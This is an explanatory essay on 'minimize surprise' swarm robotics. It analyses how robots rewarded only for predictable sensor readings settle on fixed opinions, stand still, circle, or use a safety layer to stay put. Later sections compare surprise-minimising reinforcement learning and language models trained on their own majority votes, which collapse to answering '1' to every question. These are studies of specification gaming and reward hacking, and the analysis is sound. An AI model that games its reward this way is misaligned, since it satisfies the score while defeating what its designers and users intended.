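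Many networks need no change to give a fixed output. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, studied what networks compute when their weights are random. Their simplest case is a network with no hidden layer and no bias, whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. With four inputs, there are 16 possible input patterns and 65,536 ways to assign an output to each pattern. If all of these were equally likely, a network would output 0 for every pattern one time in 65,536. Mingard and colleagues proved that with random weights, this happens one time in 16. Adding a bias or extra layers of a standard type makes nearly constant outputs even more common.

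Their proofs do not cover the robots' controller, which has three hidden units with S-shaped curves. However, its starting weights are between −0.5 and 0.5, small enough to keep each hidden unit near the middle of its curve whatever the sensor readings. A rough calculation suggests that well over four in five random controllers already give the same opinion for every input, assuming that an output above one half counts as white and that s1 stays at 1. Most of the first generation therefore probably started with a fixed opinion, which selection only had to preserve.

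The predictor did have to change. Its random weights are equally small, so its first forecasts are all near 0.5. In a unanimous swarm, s0 is 0 or 1, so a forecast of 0.5 scores only half the maximum. A swarm with mixed opinions would score 0.81 at this stage. *Engineered Self-Organization for Resilient Robot Self-Assembly with Minimal Surprise* (2019) explains that, in general, a controller and predictor reach high fitness with this method only if the robots' actions lead to the readings that the predictor forecasts.

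From there, for a swarm that always chooses white, every increase of 0.03 in the forecast for s0 adds 0.01 to F, and once the forecast passes 0.81, this swarm scores higher than the mixed one. This improvement requires no information, because the right forecast is the same on every floor. A swarm that decides correctly needs a more complex controller and predictor. The controller has to respond to neighbours or to the floor in the right direction, and the predictor has to forecast a high s0 on white floors and a low one on black floors. A mutation that supplies only one of these may not increase F.

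Because the robots share a genome, one fixed output makes the whole swarm unanimous. If every robot had its own genome, a robot that fixed its opinion would gain no direct advantage over its neighbours. Its s0 leaves out its own opinion, so it would make their readings steadier but not its own.

Copying a fixed output across agents steadies their sensor readings in some experiments but not others. On Hamann's ring, agents that all kept their direction still passed one another, so their readings kept changing. In the colour task, neighbours sense the output directly, so a constant output keeps their readings steady.

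This does not mean that the network was too simple for the task. With a reward for correct opinions and an easier floor, all ten controllers in Kaiser's 2024 study led their swarms to the correct consensus in every evaluation during evolution. Neighbours' opinions influenced the output most in seven of them, the floor sensor in two and the robot's previous opinion in one. Those runs presumably also started with many controllers that ignored their inputs, but the reward gave them zero on half the floors.

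### The conditions for collapse

Three features of the experiment together made the fixed opinion score well. The controller could influence a quantity that the predictor had to forecast, that quantity could become predictable without the swarm doing its task, and no part of the score fell when the swarm was wrong.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a formal way to check for the first condition. It represents a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from each quantity to the quantities it affects. It proves that a decision-maker can have an incentive to control a quantity only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through that quantity, to the score. In one example, a program recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the program may have an incentive to change the user's opinions.

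In the colour task, the controller's choice can affect the score through s0 but not through s2. The diagram also includes an indirect route by which a correct consensus could help the predictor, so it does not rule out an incentive to decide correctly. Everitt and colleagues note that their method cannot compare the strengths of different incentives, so the arithmetic above is also needed.

An incentive can exist without affecting what a program learns. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a small prediction problem with two random targets, both centred on zero. The intended solution was to forecast zero for each, but a forecast above 0.5 for one target, though less accurate, removed the randomness from the other at the next step. Ordinary learning programs, which corrected each forecast by its immediate error, almost never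 used this trick. Large populations often used it when the researchers added an outer loop that periodically replaced the weakest learners with copies of the strongest. Minimize surprise likewise selects genomes by their score over a whole trial, so that score includes any benefit from making later readings predictable.

Removing the conditions one at a time shows what each contributes. If only the forecasts for s2 counted, agreement would add nothing to the score, and a fast, fixed opinion would lose its advantage. The swarm would still not necessarily decide correctly, because selection would act on the controller only through how much its opinions helped the predictor. If that effect was too weak, many controllers would keep the fixed outputs they started with.

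A better formula for scoring accuracy would not remove this condition. Under proper scoring rules, a forecaster expects the highest score when it reports its true beliefs, but this assumes that it cannot affect the outcome. Chan (2022) showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that when experts can affect the outcome, these rules can reward them for manipulating events. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the highest-scoring forecast in such cases is generally not accurate. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes alternative rules, but they depend on restrictive assumptions.

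The robots' case is harder to fix this way. In those papers the forecast itself changes the outcome, but here a separate network changes it and shares in the score. The swarm's forecasts about opinions are accurate, so a rule that rewarded only honest forecasts would still give them the full score. Squared error, which is a proper rule for the floor colour, would reduce the advantage of unanimity over coin-tossing from about 0.06 to 0.02, but the fixed opinion would still score higher.

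The second condition no longer holds if the task changes. If an engineer needed the robots to agree on a colour and did not mind which, perhaps as a shared signal, the ten genomes that failed at collective perception would do this very well. The controllers and the reward would be the same, but the behaviour that makes s0 predictable would also be the behaviour the engineer wants.

Kaiser and colleagues removed the third condition by using the hybrid fitness. They kept the rest of the reward the same, including the credit for predictable opinions, and none of the best evolved swarms settled on the wrong colour in any of its six trials. The other two tests are thought experiments, since nobody is known to have run them on the colour task.

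## Easily predicted sensors and static behaviour in other robot experiments

Outside the colour task, the controllers in the minimize surprise experiments steer the robots, so they can affect almost everything the sensors detect and could make it easy to predict. Critics of surprise minimization raise a similar concern, the dark-room problem, that the easiest way to avoid surprise is to find a dark, unchanging room and stay there, yet animals do not do this. Kaiser and Hamann cite the reply by Friston and colleagues that a dark room surprises an animal whose model of the world leads it to expect something else. This reply applies less well to the robots, because their predictors start with random weights and have no such expectations. To avoid the problem, Kaiser and Hamann rely more on the swarm, since the other robots keep changing what each robot senses. In most of their experiments, however,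 the robots soon settled into positions where little changed.

### Agents without a command for standing still

The largest set of results comes from a simulated grid whose edges wrap round, so an agent that leaves on the right comes back on the left. Kaiser and Hamann placed 100 agents on it at random. Each agent filled one cell, faced one of four directions and had 14 binary sensors, one for each other cell in a block five long and three wide around it. A sensor read 1 if another agent was in the cell it covered.

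At each step, the controller chose between driving one cell forward and turning by 90 degrees. *Engineered Self-Organization for Resilient Robot Self-Assembly with Minimal Surprise* explains that the researchers included no command for doing nothing because they wanted to prevent "uninteresting behaviors" in which robots never move. But an agent could still stay in its cell by turning repeatedly or by repeatedly trying to drive into an occupied cell, because the simulator blocked such moves.

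Kaiser measured how much the best evolved agents moved, in 50 runs on each of 20 grid sizes from 11×11 to 30×30. After about 150 of the 500 time steps, almost all agents stayed in their cells. Towards the end of a run, the median share of agents changing cells at each step was between 0 and 5 per cent, depending on the grid. On the most crowded grid, the controllers chose "forward" in 97 per cent of steps, but other agents blocked them. On the emptiest grid, they chose "turn" in 97 per cent of steps.

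These figures do not prove that the controllers ignored their sensors, although they look like fixed outputs. An agent in a motionless pattern receives much the same readings at every step, so even a controller that responds to those readings will repeat its output.

The patterns are better evidence. Kaiser and Hamann sorted them into nine kinds, including lines, pairs, several types of cluster, regular lattices, and random dispersion, where agents have few or no neighbours. A line holds together because the agents at its ends face inwards and the agents between them try to drive forward. In a lattice, the agents keep turning, and their surroundings look the same in every direction.

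Random dispersion is the pattern most likely to come from a fixed output, since agents that always turned would stay in their random starting cells. On a 20×20 grid, about 37 per cent of randomly placed agents have at most one neighbour in the eight surrounding cells, compared with an average of 62 per cent in the evolved swarms that dispersed on this grid. The evolved agents must therefore have moved apart before they settled, which they could hardly have done without using their sensors.

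The predictors came closer to a fixed output. Kaiser's plots of the average forecasts contain many values near 0 or 1, which means the predictors forecast the same thing for most of the run. In lines, they forecast agents in the two cells ahead and the two behind. In a square lattice, every agent should have a neighbour two cells ahead and a neighbour two cells behind, but most predictors forecast no neighbours. This mistake affected only two of the 14 sensors, so the score stayed high.

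### How density and noise changed the outcome

The median best fitness was lowest on the 15×15 grid, at 0.71, and highest on the 29×29 grid, at 0.93. As on Hamann's ring, the sensor readings were hardest to predict at medium density.

We can therefore infer little about the networks from a high score on a sparse grid. The table illustrates this by comparing the evolved scores with those of a predictor that always outputs 0 while the agents stay in random positions.

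| Grid | Share of cells occupied | Always forecasting 0 | Median best fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15×15 | 44% | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 20×20 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 29×29 | 12% | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Most of the 0.93 score comes from the grid being so empty. Evolution raised the score by about 0.05 on this grid, compared with 0.15 on the 15×15 grid, where the final score was much lower.

Density also affected which patterns appeared. Only tightly packed groups formed on the smallest grids, where agents could barely move, and random dispersion was common on the largest. Seven of the nine patterns appeared on the 16×16 grid, more than on any other. Based on such results, the researchers used only two medium densities in the 2019 study, because on much fuller or emptier grids robots could score well by turning on the spot and predicting that all or none of the cells around them were occupied.

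They also tested what happens when the sensors are unreliable. In these runs, each binary reading flipped with a probability of 5, 10 or 15 per cent, and evolution started afresh at each noise level, with 20 runs per level. These are the results on the 20×20 grid:

| Result | No noise | 5% noise | 10% noise | 15% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs ending in random dispersion | 40% | 80% | 85% | 100% |
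| Runs ending in lines | 22.5% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs ending in pairs | 27.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs ending in clusters | 10% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Median best fitness | 0.805 | 0.768 | 0.725 | 0.699 |

At 15 per cent noise, every run ended in random dispersion. Kaiser and Hamann explain that an agent in a line may briefly miss the neighbour in front of it and turn, which breaks the line. A dispersed agent that turns or moves by mistake changes little. On the more crowded 15×15 grid, noise favoured tightly packed groups for a similar reason, since an agent surrounded by others cannot leave even if its controller outputs a move. Such groups rose from 80 per cent of runs without noise to 95 per cent at the highest noise level, while lines fell from 15 per cent to none.

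A short calculation, not in the paper, supports the explanation. If a share p of the readings flips at random, a forecast that used to be right with probability A is now right with probability

p + (1 − 2p) A

Without noise, swarms that formed lines on the 20×20 grid scored 0.833 on average and dispersed swarms 0.779. At 15 per cent noise, these scores would fall to 0.733 and 0.695 if the agents behaved exactly as before. Lines would still score higher, yet they disappeared, which suggests that noise disrupted the agents' movements as well as the scoring. Noise cannot disrupt a controller that always outputs "forward", so the controllers that formed lines were probably using their sensors. The measured score of 0.699 is close to the 0.695 expected for a dispersed swarm.

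The pressure towards predictable readings therefore favoured any behaviour that kept the readings steady, which did not always mean ignoring the sensors. With reliable sensors, this behaviour could be a line that the agents had to form and maintain. With unreliable ones, it was a looser arrangement that a few wrong turns would not disrupt.

### Robots held still by their safety layer

Kaiser and Hamann then moved to the Thymio II, a small two-wheeled robot. They first simulated swarms of ten in square arenas between 0.7 and 1.5 m on a side. The controller set the speed of each wheel, so these robots, unlike the grid agents, could stop. Each robot had seven sensors that detected other robots within about 10 cm and two that measured light reflected from the floor, which changed at the edge of the arena.

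Testing a large population of genomes on real robots would have taken too long and worn the robots out, so the researchers used an algorithm that stores a single genome, tests a mutated copy for ten seconds and keeps the better of the two. One in five tests re-evaluated the current best genome instead of a mutated copy. Each simulated run had 1,000 tests, with 20 runs for each of five arena sizes.

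A safety layer between the controller and the motors protected the robots from damage. It stopped robots from driving roughly straight ahead when they detected another robot in front, from reversing when they detected one behind, and from driving on at the arena's edge. They could still turn on the spot to get out of a deadlock. The fitness function kept scoring while the layer intervened, so a robot held in place kept gaining fitness from its steady sensor readings.

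The median best fitness was between 0.88 and 0.95, depending on the arena. Kaiser and Hamann ran each best genome for another 100 seconds and classified the robots' behaviour in the last 50. In most of the evolved swarms, the robots had stopped, either in groups or spread out, or were spinning on the spot well away from one another. In most runs, they covered less than 1 m on average in those 50 seconds, out of a possible 6.3 m.

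In most of the stopped groups, the safety layer held the robots still. In many spread-out swarms, the robots drove to different parts of the arena's edge, where the layer stopped them too. Kaiser had noted when describing the set-up that robots could exploit these stops to make their surroundings easy to predict.

Neither text explains why evolution used the safety layer when a controller could have output a speed of zero. One plausible reason is that stopping the robot through its outputs requires both to be very close to zero, whereas a robot already facing an obstacle will stay still for a wide range of forward speeds. Many more sets of weights would therefore keep it still.

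When the safety layer stops a robot, the controller is still commanding it to drive. If an engineer reused the controller without the layer, or with different safety rules, the robot might push into its neighbours or leave the arena. Kaiser thinks the layer probably had a large influence on the results and planned to study its effect, but neither text reports runs without it.

Kaiser's thesis reports eight runs of evolution on real Thymios in each of three arenas, with median best fitness from 0.81 in the smallest to 0.94 in the largest. Most swarms again ended up stopped or spinning, except in the smallest arena, where half of the runs produced mixed behaviour. Kaiser suspects that crowding and real-world noise made it hard to evolve a swarm that stood still or spun reliably.

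### Robots with boxes to push

An empty arena gives robots little to do, so the researchers next scattered small wooden cubes over the floor. They fitted four robots with a bulldozer blade and a sensor that measured how hard the blade was pushing. Kaiser hoped for behaviour such as clearing a building site or pushing the cubes into clusters. The fitness function still rewarded only prediction.

The safety layer had more functions here. It made a robot drive away from anything too close and turn round at the edge of the arena. When a robot was pushing more than about ten cubes, the layer turned it away from them. It also stopped any robot that had been reversing for more than nine seconds, because the blade could not measure force in that direction.

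The median best fitness in simulation was at least 0.97, and most evolved robots turned on the spot or drove in small circles. At the start of a run they usually moved apart until they no longer detected one another, and could push a few cubes aside as they did so. After that, a robot circling the same small patch had nothing near it or against its blade, and the carpet under it always reflected about the same amount of light. Constant forecasts were enough for all of its sensors in an evenly lit arena, but in a second arena with a lamp over the centre, its light readings rose and fell as it circled.

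Some robots reversed instead, until the safety layer stopped them at the edge. Their rear sensors then detected the outer wall at a constant distance, and once every robot had parked this way, nothing in the arena changed.

The robots were more active in a minority of runs. In a few, they followed one another in a ring. In others, they drove across the arena pushing cubes and relied on the safety layer to turn them round at the edge. Robots could push cubes and still score highly, partly because the safety layer limited how many cubes each robot could push, which kept the force readings low.

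On real robots, Kaiser and Hamann report five runs, one of which ended early because of a connection error. Of the other four, three led to circling and one to reversing, with a median best fitness of 0.91. Kaiser's thesis reports 16 runs, eight with few cubes and eight with many. Three ended in reversing, three in driving about the arena, and the other ten in circling. No robot pushed any cubes in the final tests. The circling robots were on patches that were already clear, and those driving about were in arenas with no cubes left.

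The robots had therefore changed their surroundings during evolution and then benefited from the change. Kaiser also found evidence of this in simulation. When the researchers put the robots back at their starting positions and scattered the cubes again, the best genomes scored significantly lower than they had at the end of evolution. In another 20 runs without the reset, the difference was no longer significant. Those runs took place in the arena with the lamp, and many of the robots had moved to the dim edges, so their position may have mattered as much as the missing cubes.

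Kaiser describes the robots as having an innate motivation to clear an area because clearing it simplifies their predictions. The robots do clear space, but each one stops once its own path is free, so a designer could not rely on this reward to clear the whole floor.

### What selection added to random controllers

A controller with random weights might also make robots stand still or go in circles, so this behaviour alone does not show that the reward caused it. Kaiser and Hamann therefore tested random pairs of controller and predictor in the same settings.

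In the Thymio arenas, the random pairs had a median fitness of at most 0.58, far below that of the evolved pairs. Their behaviour was more varied, and in many swarms some robots stopped while others circled. Kaiser and Hamann assume that this mixture is harder to predict because sensor readings change over time and differ between robots.

But the random robots were no more active than the evolved ones. Many of the random swarms also stopped, and the greatest average distance any of them covered in the second half of the test was 2.02 m, compared with 2.87 m for the evolved swarms. Among the box-pushing robots, circling was the most common behaviour for both random and evolved controllers. Selection therefore removed many of the intermediate behaviours, such as driving in wide circles and occasionally hitting a cube, and left those with steadier sensor readings, rather than making active robots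 idle.

In a more informative comparison from the grid experiments, Kaiser and Hamann generated 5,000 random pairs for each of the 50 runs on a grid size and kept the pair that predicted best. This took as many evaluations as a run of evolution but involved no copying or mutation. The evolved pairs scored higher on every grid, but the mix of patterns differed significantly on only two of the 20 grid sizes. With 50 runs per grid and a strict correction for multiple tests, the tests could have missed smaller differences. Still, choosing pairs by prediction score seems to account for much of the pattern mix, even without evolution.

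Evolution made the swarms' arrangements more precise. With all grid sizes combined, lines, pairs and squares, which require agents to take up exact positions, were most frequent among the evolved swarms. On grids of 19×19 and larger, more of the agents belonged to the swarm's main pattern in evolved swarms than in swarms chosen from random pairs. These results suggest that prediction-only fitness can produce more than idleness, because the agents ended up motionless but in arrangements that random weights seldom produced.

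### Diversity compared with novelty search

*Evolution of Diverse Swarm Behaviors with Minimal Surprise* compares the method with novelty search, which rewards new behaviour. Kaiser and Hamann ran both methods 50 times on the 15×15 and 20×20 grids. Novelty search needs a definition of "different", and they tried two. One compared the agents' average sensor readings at the end of a run, and the other compared their average distance from the centre of the swarm.

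To measure diversity, they calculated how far each method's mix of patterns was from an even spread over eight patterns (a ninth, swirls, was added later). A value of 0 would mean that all eight were equally common.

| Method | 15×15 grid | 20×20 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize surprise | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Novelty search, sensor readings | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Novelty search, distance from centre | 0.33 | 0.35 |

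By this measure, minimize surprise did about as well as novelty search on the smaller grid and somewhat worse than the better version of novelty search on the larger one. The researchers point out that the comparison is uneven, because it uses only the 50 best genomes from minimize surprise but all 250,000 that novelty search produced.

The same imbalance affects quality, which they measured as the share of agents that belonged to the pattern. Minimize surprise did better than the version based on sensor readings on both grids, and better than the other version on the smaller grid. In their later study, Kaiser and Hamann also picked the 50 best genomes from novelty search. These had higher quality than the ones from minimize surprise, but most of them formed groups of some kind. They concede that picking the best genome for each pattern would beat minimize surprise on both diversity and quality.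 The practical advantage of their method is that each run produces a finished solution, so nobody has to sort through thousands of candidates.

For both measures, the researchers classified each swarm by the agents' positions in the last time step, using a list of patterns they drew up after seeing what their own method had produced. A moving flock would have counted as whatever pattern it resembled at that moment. The results therefore compare the variety of arrangements but do not show whether novelty search produced more active swarms.

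### When standing still counts as gaming

The robots in these experiments satisfied the objective as written, scoring up to 0.99. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as satisfying the objective as written without achieving the intended outcome, so whether these robots gamed the specification depends on what someone wanted them to do.

Kaiser and Hamann wrote in 2020 that their method is biased towards "boring behaviors", but they regarded many of the results as useful. Dispersed robots could monitor a large area, and robots in a line could push a heavy object or cross a gap too wide for one robot. In their view, the user looks through the results of several runs and picks a suitable one. Kaiser adds that predictable robots may generally be safe and reliable. On this view, the boring behaviors are not failures, because the reward was never meant to specify a task or a particular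 pattern on the grid.

A designer who wanted activity would judge the same swarms differently. A swarm that spreads out and then turns on the spot would suit a company that needs fixed observation posts in a warehouse, but not one that needs robots to patrol it. The genome, fitness score and movements are the same in both cases, so deciding whether the robots have gamed the reward requires a statement of the designer's purpose, preferably written before the run.

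A few of these cases look less neutral given the aims the researchers stated. They left out a stop command because they did not want robots that never moved, but the agents stayed in their cells anyway. This is close to gaming in the strict sense, though it concerns a rule of the simulation rather than the fitness function. Kaiser and Hamann do not treat it as a failure, since blocked moves also hold their lines together. The box experiments had the looser aim of getting robots to interact with one another and with objects. Robots that circled on cleared ground met this aim only during evolution, while they were still clearing it.

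The colour task differs from all of these because the robots had a question to answer and the floor determined the right answer.

Kaiser and Hamann observed that most runs will produce a trivial behaviour when it brings immediate success at prediction. They left open whether real applications are complex enough to prevent this, and the disagreement partly depends on the answer. The cubes, an early test of this, made the surroundings less predictable at first, but the robots could push them out of the way. In 13 of the 16 real-robot runs in Kaiser's thesis, the swarm still finished by circling or reversing.

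## Whether the fault lies in evolution or in the reward

Under the prediction reward, a swarm that always answers "white" scores about as well as one that answers correctly, so a stronger optimiser might only reach the fixed opinion sooner. A better search method or a more capable agent might still have avoided it, since it evolved in very small networks under an algorithm that only copies, mutates and selects. Kaiser proposes two changes to the search for future work, neither of which would change the reward. One would evolve the wiring of the networks as well as their weights. The other would evolve controller and predictor in turn, so that each could adapt while the other stayed fixed.

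No one seems to have published results from running the colour task with a different optimiser. But animal researchers have been asking the same question for longer, and others have given similar rewards to very different learning systems.

### The dark-room objection

Friston's free-energy principle, which loosely inspired minimize surprise, holds that organisms constantly perceive and act in ways that keep their surprise low. If an organism's model of the world gives an observation o the probability p(o), the surprise of o is −ln p(o). An observation with probability 1 has a surprise of 0, and less probable observations have higher surprise.

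An organism usually cannot calculate this directly, because many hidden causes could have produced the same observation. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* gives the usual way round the problem, which is to minimise a different quantity, the free energy:

free energy = D − ln p(o)

D measures how far the organism's beliefs about the hidden causes are from the beliefs that its model and the observation justify. D is never negative, so free energy is never smaller than surprise. An organism can lower its free energy by revising its beliefs, which reduces D, or by acting so that it receives observations its model makes likely. These roughly match the two ways a robot can raise its score, which are forecasting better and behaving more predictably.

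The dark-room objection follows the principle to an awkward conclusion:

1. Organisms act so as to minimise surprise in the long run.
2. Sensory input that hardly changes causes little surprise.
3. In a dark, unchanging room, sensory input hardly changes.
4. Organisms should therefore look for a dark room and stay in it.
5. They do not do this. Animals leave their shelters to forage, play and explore.

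Since the conclusion is false, at least one of the first three statements must be false too. Friston and his collaborators reject the second. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains that the objection confuses the entropy H[S], which measures the variety of states an animal visits, with H[S|m], the long-term surprise given a particular model m. A dark room makes H[S] small, but it does not make H[S|m] small if the model includes an expectation of food, water and company. Such expectations can be innate, like an aversion to dehydration produced by natural selection, or learned.

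Suppose an animal's model gives an hour alone in the dark a probability of 0.001 and an hour of ordinary foraging a probability of 0.2. The dark hour then has a surprise of 6.9 and the foraging hour 1.6. The animal minimises surprise by going out, even though its sensory input changes far more outside.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since repeated the objection. In a passage from one of his books, quoted in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, he argues that anyone who really wanted to reduce surprise would stay in a dark room and "come out as little as possible". This would be a biological dead end, so he concludes that perception and action must also serve other purposes. *Active Inference* again answers that surprise depends on a model. Models differ between species and between individuals, so one has to work out case by case what an animal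 is minimising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* gives the example of a bat, which, unlike a human, may well expect to spend long periods in a dark room.

This answer rescues the principle but weakens it, because if surprise depends on the animal's expectations, the principle alone does not predict whether the animal will stay in or go out. A biologist has to know the expectations first, and inferring them from the animal's behaviour would make the explanation circular. Friston and colleagues seem to accept part of this, writing in a passage that *Active Inference* quotes that the principle "will need to be unpacked carefully in each sphere of its application".

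### What the reply requires of a robot

In the reply, the animal's expectations keep it out of the dark room. Its innate expectations come from natural selection, which favours survival and reproduction. An animal that expected an empty dark room would starve there. The reply therefore relies on a second criterion, separate from prediction, that shaped the animal's model in advance.

*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes a related distinction between agents with and without preferences built into their models. An agent without preferences minimises free energy by adjusting its beliefs to match its surroundings. An agent with preferences also acts to reach the states it prefers, which solves the dark-room problem.

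Kaiser and Hamann apply the reply to robots, saying that an agent minimises surprise for its own niche, which in their case is the simulated world or the arena. But the robots are rewarded only for prediction, and selection can change the predictor as freely as the controller, so a robot that evolves in a quiet arena can evolve to expect quiet.

In the colour task, evolution can move the forecasts of neighbours' opinions from their starting point near 0.5 to 1, where a swarm that always chooses white is as unsurprising as possible. If the forecasts had to stay near 0.5, a unanimous swarm would keep scoring worse than one with mixed opinions. Unanimity would surprise the robots much as a dark room surprises an animal. Moving the forecasts to 1 is like raising the animal's probability of a dark hour from 0.001 to 0.99, which cuts the surprise from 6.9 to 0.01.

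To make use of the reply, a designer would have to give the robots the right expectations and prevent evolution from overwriting them. Freezing the forecast at 0.5 would stop the swarm from settling on a fixed colour, but it would reward permanent disagreement. A useful expectation would have to include information about the task, which rewarding prediction was partly meant to avoid.

### Surprise minimisation in an unstable world

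In *SMiRL* (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning), Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) let the agent's expectations change but put the agent in a world where unexpected events keep happening. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The method has no population of genomes, so it tests surprise minimisation without evolution.

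At the start of each episode, such as one game, the program begins a new record of the states the agent encounters. It fits a simple probability model to the record and calculates the reward for the next state s:

r = log p(s)

The program then adds s to the record and updates the model. Suppose a single sensor has read 0 eight times and 1 twice. With natural logarithms, the reward is ln 0.8, or −0.22, for another 0 and ln 0.2, or −1.61, for another 1. Familiar states therefore give higher rewards, and each return to a familiar state makes it more familiar. The network that chooses the actions also receives the model's current parameters, so it can learn how its actions will affect later rewards.

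SMiRL's reward differs from the robots' fitness function because it depends on how familiar a state is, not on whether the agent predicted it. A robot driving past a regular series of landmarks could predict each one perfectly and still keep meeting different states. One might therefore expect SMiRL's reward to favour inactivity even more than the fitness function does.

Its agents were nevertheless active. In one experiment, an agent played Tetris, in which completed rows of falling pieces disappear and the game ends when the stack gets too high. Berseth and colleagues gave the agent no reward for clearing rows or surviving. After 3,000 epochs of training, it played almost perfectly and no longer lost games, matching an agent trained directly on a penalty for losing. The results are averages over six training runs. Two methods that rewarded novelty did worse as training went on, because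 their agents made new patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows.

A fixed output would score badly in this game. If the agent dropped every piece in the same column, the stack would rise and the board would keep changing until the game ended. To keep the board familiar, the agent has to look at each piece and put it where it helps clear a row.

Berseth and colleagues call an environment unstable if unexpected events keep happening whatever the agent does. To measure this, they compared the entropy of the states, or how varied they were, under three kinds of agent: one minimising surprise, one seeking novelty and one acting at random. The table gives the differences in entropy between each of the first two agents and the random agent. A negative total indicates an unstable environment.

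| Game | Novelty-seeking agent | SMiRL agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Space Invaders | +1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Berzerk | +17.2 | −2.9 | +14.3 |

In Tetris, random play produces nearly as much variety as novelty-seeking, and reducing that variety takes skill. In Berzerk, an Atari game, random play is almost as monotonous as play that minimises surprise. Berseth and colleagues write that their surprise-minimising method may find trivial solutions in static environments, and they expected it to do poorly on most Atari games. They chose their main tasks because those tasks were unstable, so the good results come from environments that suited the method.

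Instability helps only if the agent can reduce it, and if the action that reduces it is also the useful one. Clearing rows in Tetris meets both conditions. The colour task does not, because the robots' opinions cannot steady the floor readings, and the robots can steady their neighbours' reports by agreeing on a colour without checking the floor.

SMiRL's results are therefore evidence against the idea that rewarding low surprise always leads to idleness. They do not suggest that reinforcement learning would have prevented idleness in the swarm, because Berseth and colleagues changed the environment, the reward and the optimiser at the same time.

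### A robot that learned without an evolutionary algorithm

Kaiser's thesis includes a small trial of minimize surprise with ordinary machine learning. It used one simulated Thymio II robot in a 1 m by 1 m arena with an L-shaped obstacle. The predictor, a feedforward network, used five distance readings and the two wheel speeds to predict the next five distance readings. Every 750 time steps, the program tested the predictor on the newest data and then trained it by gradient descent, which changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error.

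The controller was a short rule instead of a network. If one chosen sensor read above a threshold, the robot turned in a set direction. If not, it checked a second sensor against a second threshold and turned if the reading was higher. Otherwise it drove straight. The rule had six adjustable parts: two sensors, two thresholds and two turning directions.

The controller still had no right answers to learn from, so the program changed one randomly chosen part of the rule and restarted the predictor with random weights. It did this after a very low test score, an intervention by the safety layer, scores that had levelled off too low, or 15 negative scores in a row.

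All eight runs ended with the robot following the walls around part of the arena, four clockwise and four anticlockwise. The runs averaged about 16 minutes of simulated time. Unlike most of the evolved Thymio swarms, these robots kept moving. Kaiser's example of a finished rule used two of the sensors to trigger turns.

Kaiser changed several things besides the optimiser, so the new optimiser may not be what prevented the collapse. The rule contained no command for standing still, and a robot with nothing in range of its sensors always drove on. Rules that led the robot into obstacles triggered the safety layer and did not last.

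The score was different too. Kaiser used the coefficient of determination, R², which compares the forecasting error with the variation in the readings:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the readings from their mean)

If the readings hardly vary, the denominator in R² is tiny and even small errors lower the score sharply. Suppose the readings typically differ from their mean by 0.01 and the forecasts miss by 0.06. Then R² is 1 − 0.0036/0.0001, or −35, while the evolved robots' fitness function would give the same forecasts 0.94 out of 1. Kaiser reports that when the score fell below −25, the robot had usually got stuck in a corner. Its readings there were probably almost constant, so this program rejected the rule in a situation that would have earned an evolved robot high fitness.

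As Kaiser points out, random changes to the rule also worked much like mutation, so only the predictor had a truly different optimiser. The trial suggests that the choice of score and available actions can keep a robot moving, but it does not isolate the effect of the optimiser. First attempts at following a line and driving through a maze were not promising. Kaiser concluded that the machine-learning version needs careful configuration, whereas an evolutionary algorithm works without it.

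### Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

Language models provide a closer comparison, although they are far larger than the robots' networks and have learned a great deal before reinforcement learning adjusts their weights by gradient descent. Researchers often train them on mathematics problems and reward correct answers. If the correct answers are not available, they can use a majority vote instead. The model answers the same question many times, and each response earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise. *TTRL* (2025) applies this method to unlabelled test questions. The reward depends on agreement among the model's own answers, just as part of the robots' fitness depended on agreement in the swarm.

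In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tested how long such training can continue. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. At each training step, it answered 16 questions 32 times each. The largest question set, DAPO, contained 17,398 problems. For comparison, they trained the same model with the same algorithm using the correct answers.

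At first, the model trained on its own majority votes improved about as fast as the one trained on correct answers. Its accuracy on three separate sets of competition problems roughly doubled, peaking after 400 to 600 steps, before it had seen all the questions once. Accuracy then fell sharply while the reward for agreement jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every question with incoherent text followed by the final answer 1. The model trained on correct answers kept improving.

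The model had therefore converged on one answer regardless of the question. Shafayat and colleagues explain that this is optimal under the reward, because the answers of a model that always gives the same one always agree with each other. A model that always answered correctly would earn the same reward, so, as in the colour task, the reward favours neither the right answer nor the wrong one.

### Why the vote helps at first

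A majority vote is often right when training begins, and its mistakes may do little harm. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) report that the TTRL method raised the share of problems on which Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was correct from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent on one benchmark. They explain that each training step combines the corrections from many questions into one change to the weights. A single question contributed less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong votes push the weights in different directions and largely cancel out, while correct votes tend to push them in the same direction.

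Wilson and colleagues checked this by corrupting the correct rewards and comparing the direction of the resulting change to the model with the original direction. On their scale, 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Reversing about 20 per cent of the rewards at random left the value at about 1. Reversing the same share systematically, by targeting the longest correct and the shortest incorrect responses, lowered it to 0.29. When this rule reversed 31 per cent of the rewards, the value fell to −0.13, so training would have pushed the model slightly away from the right direction.

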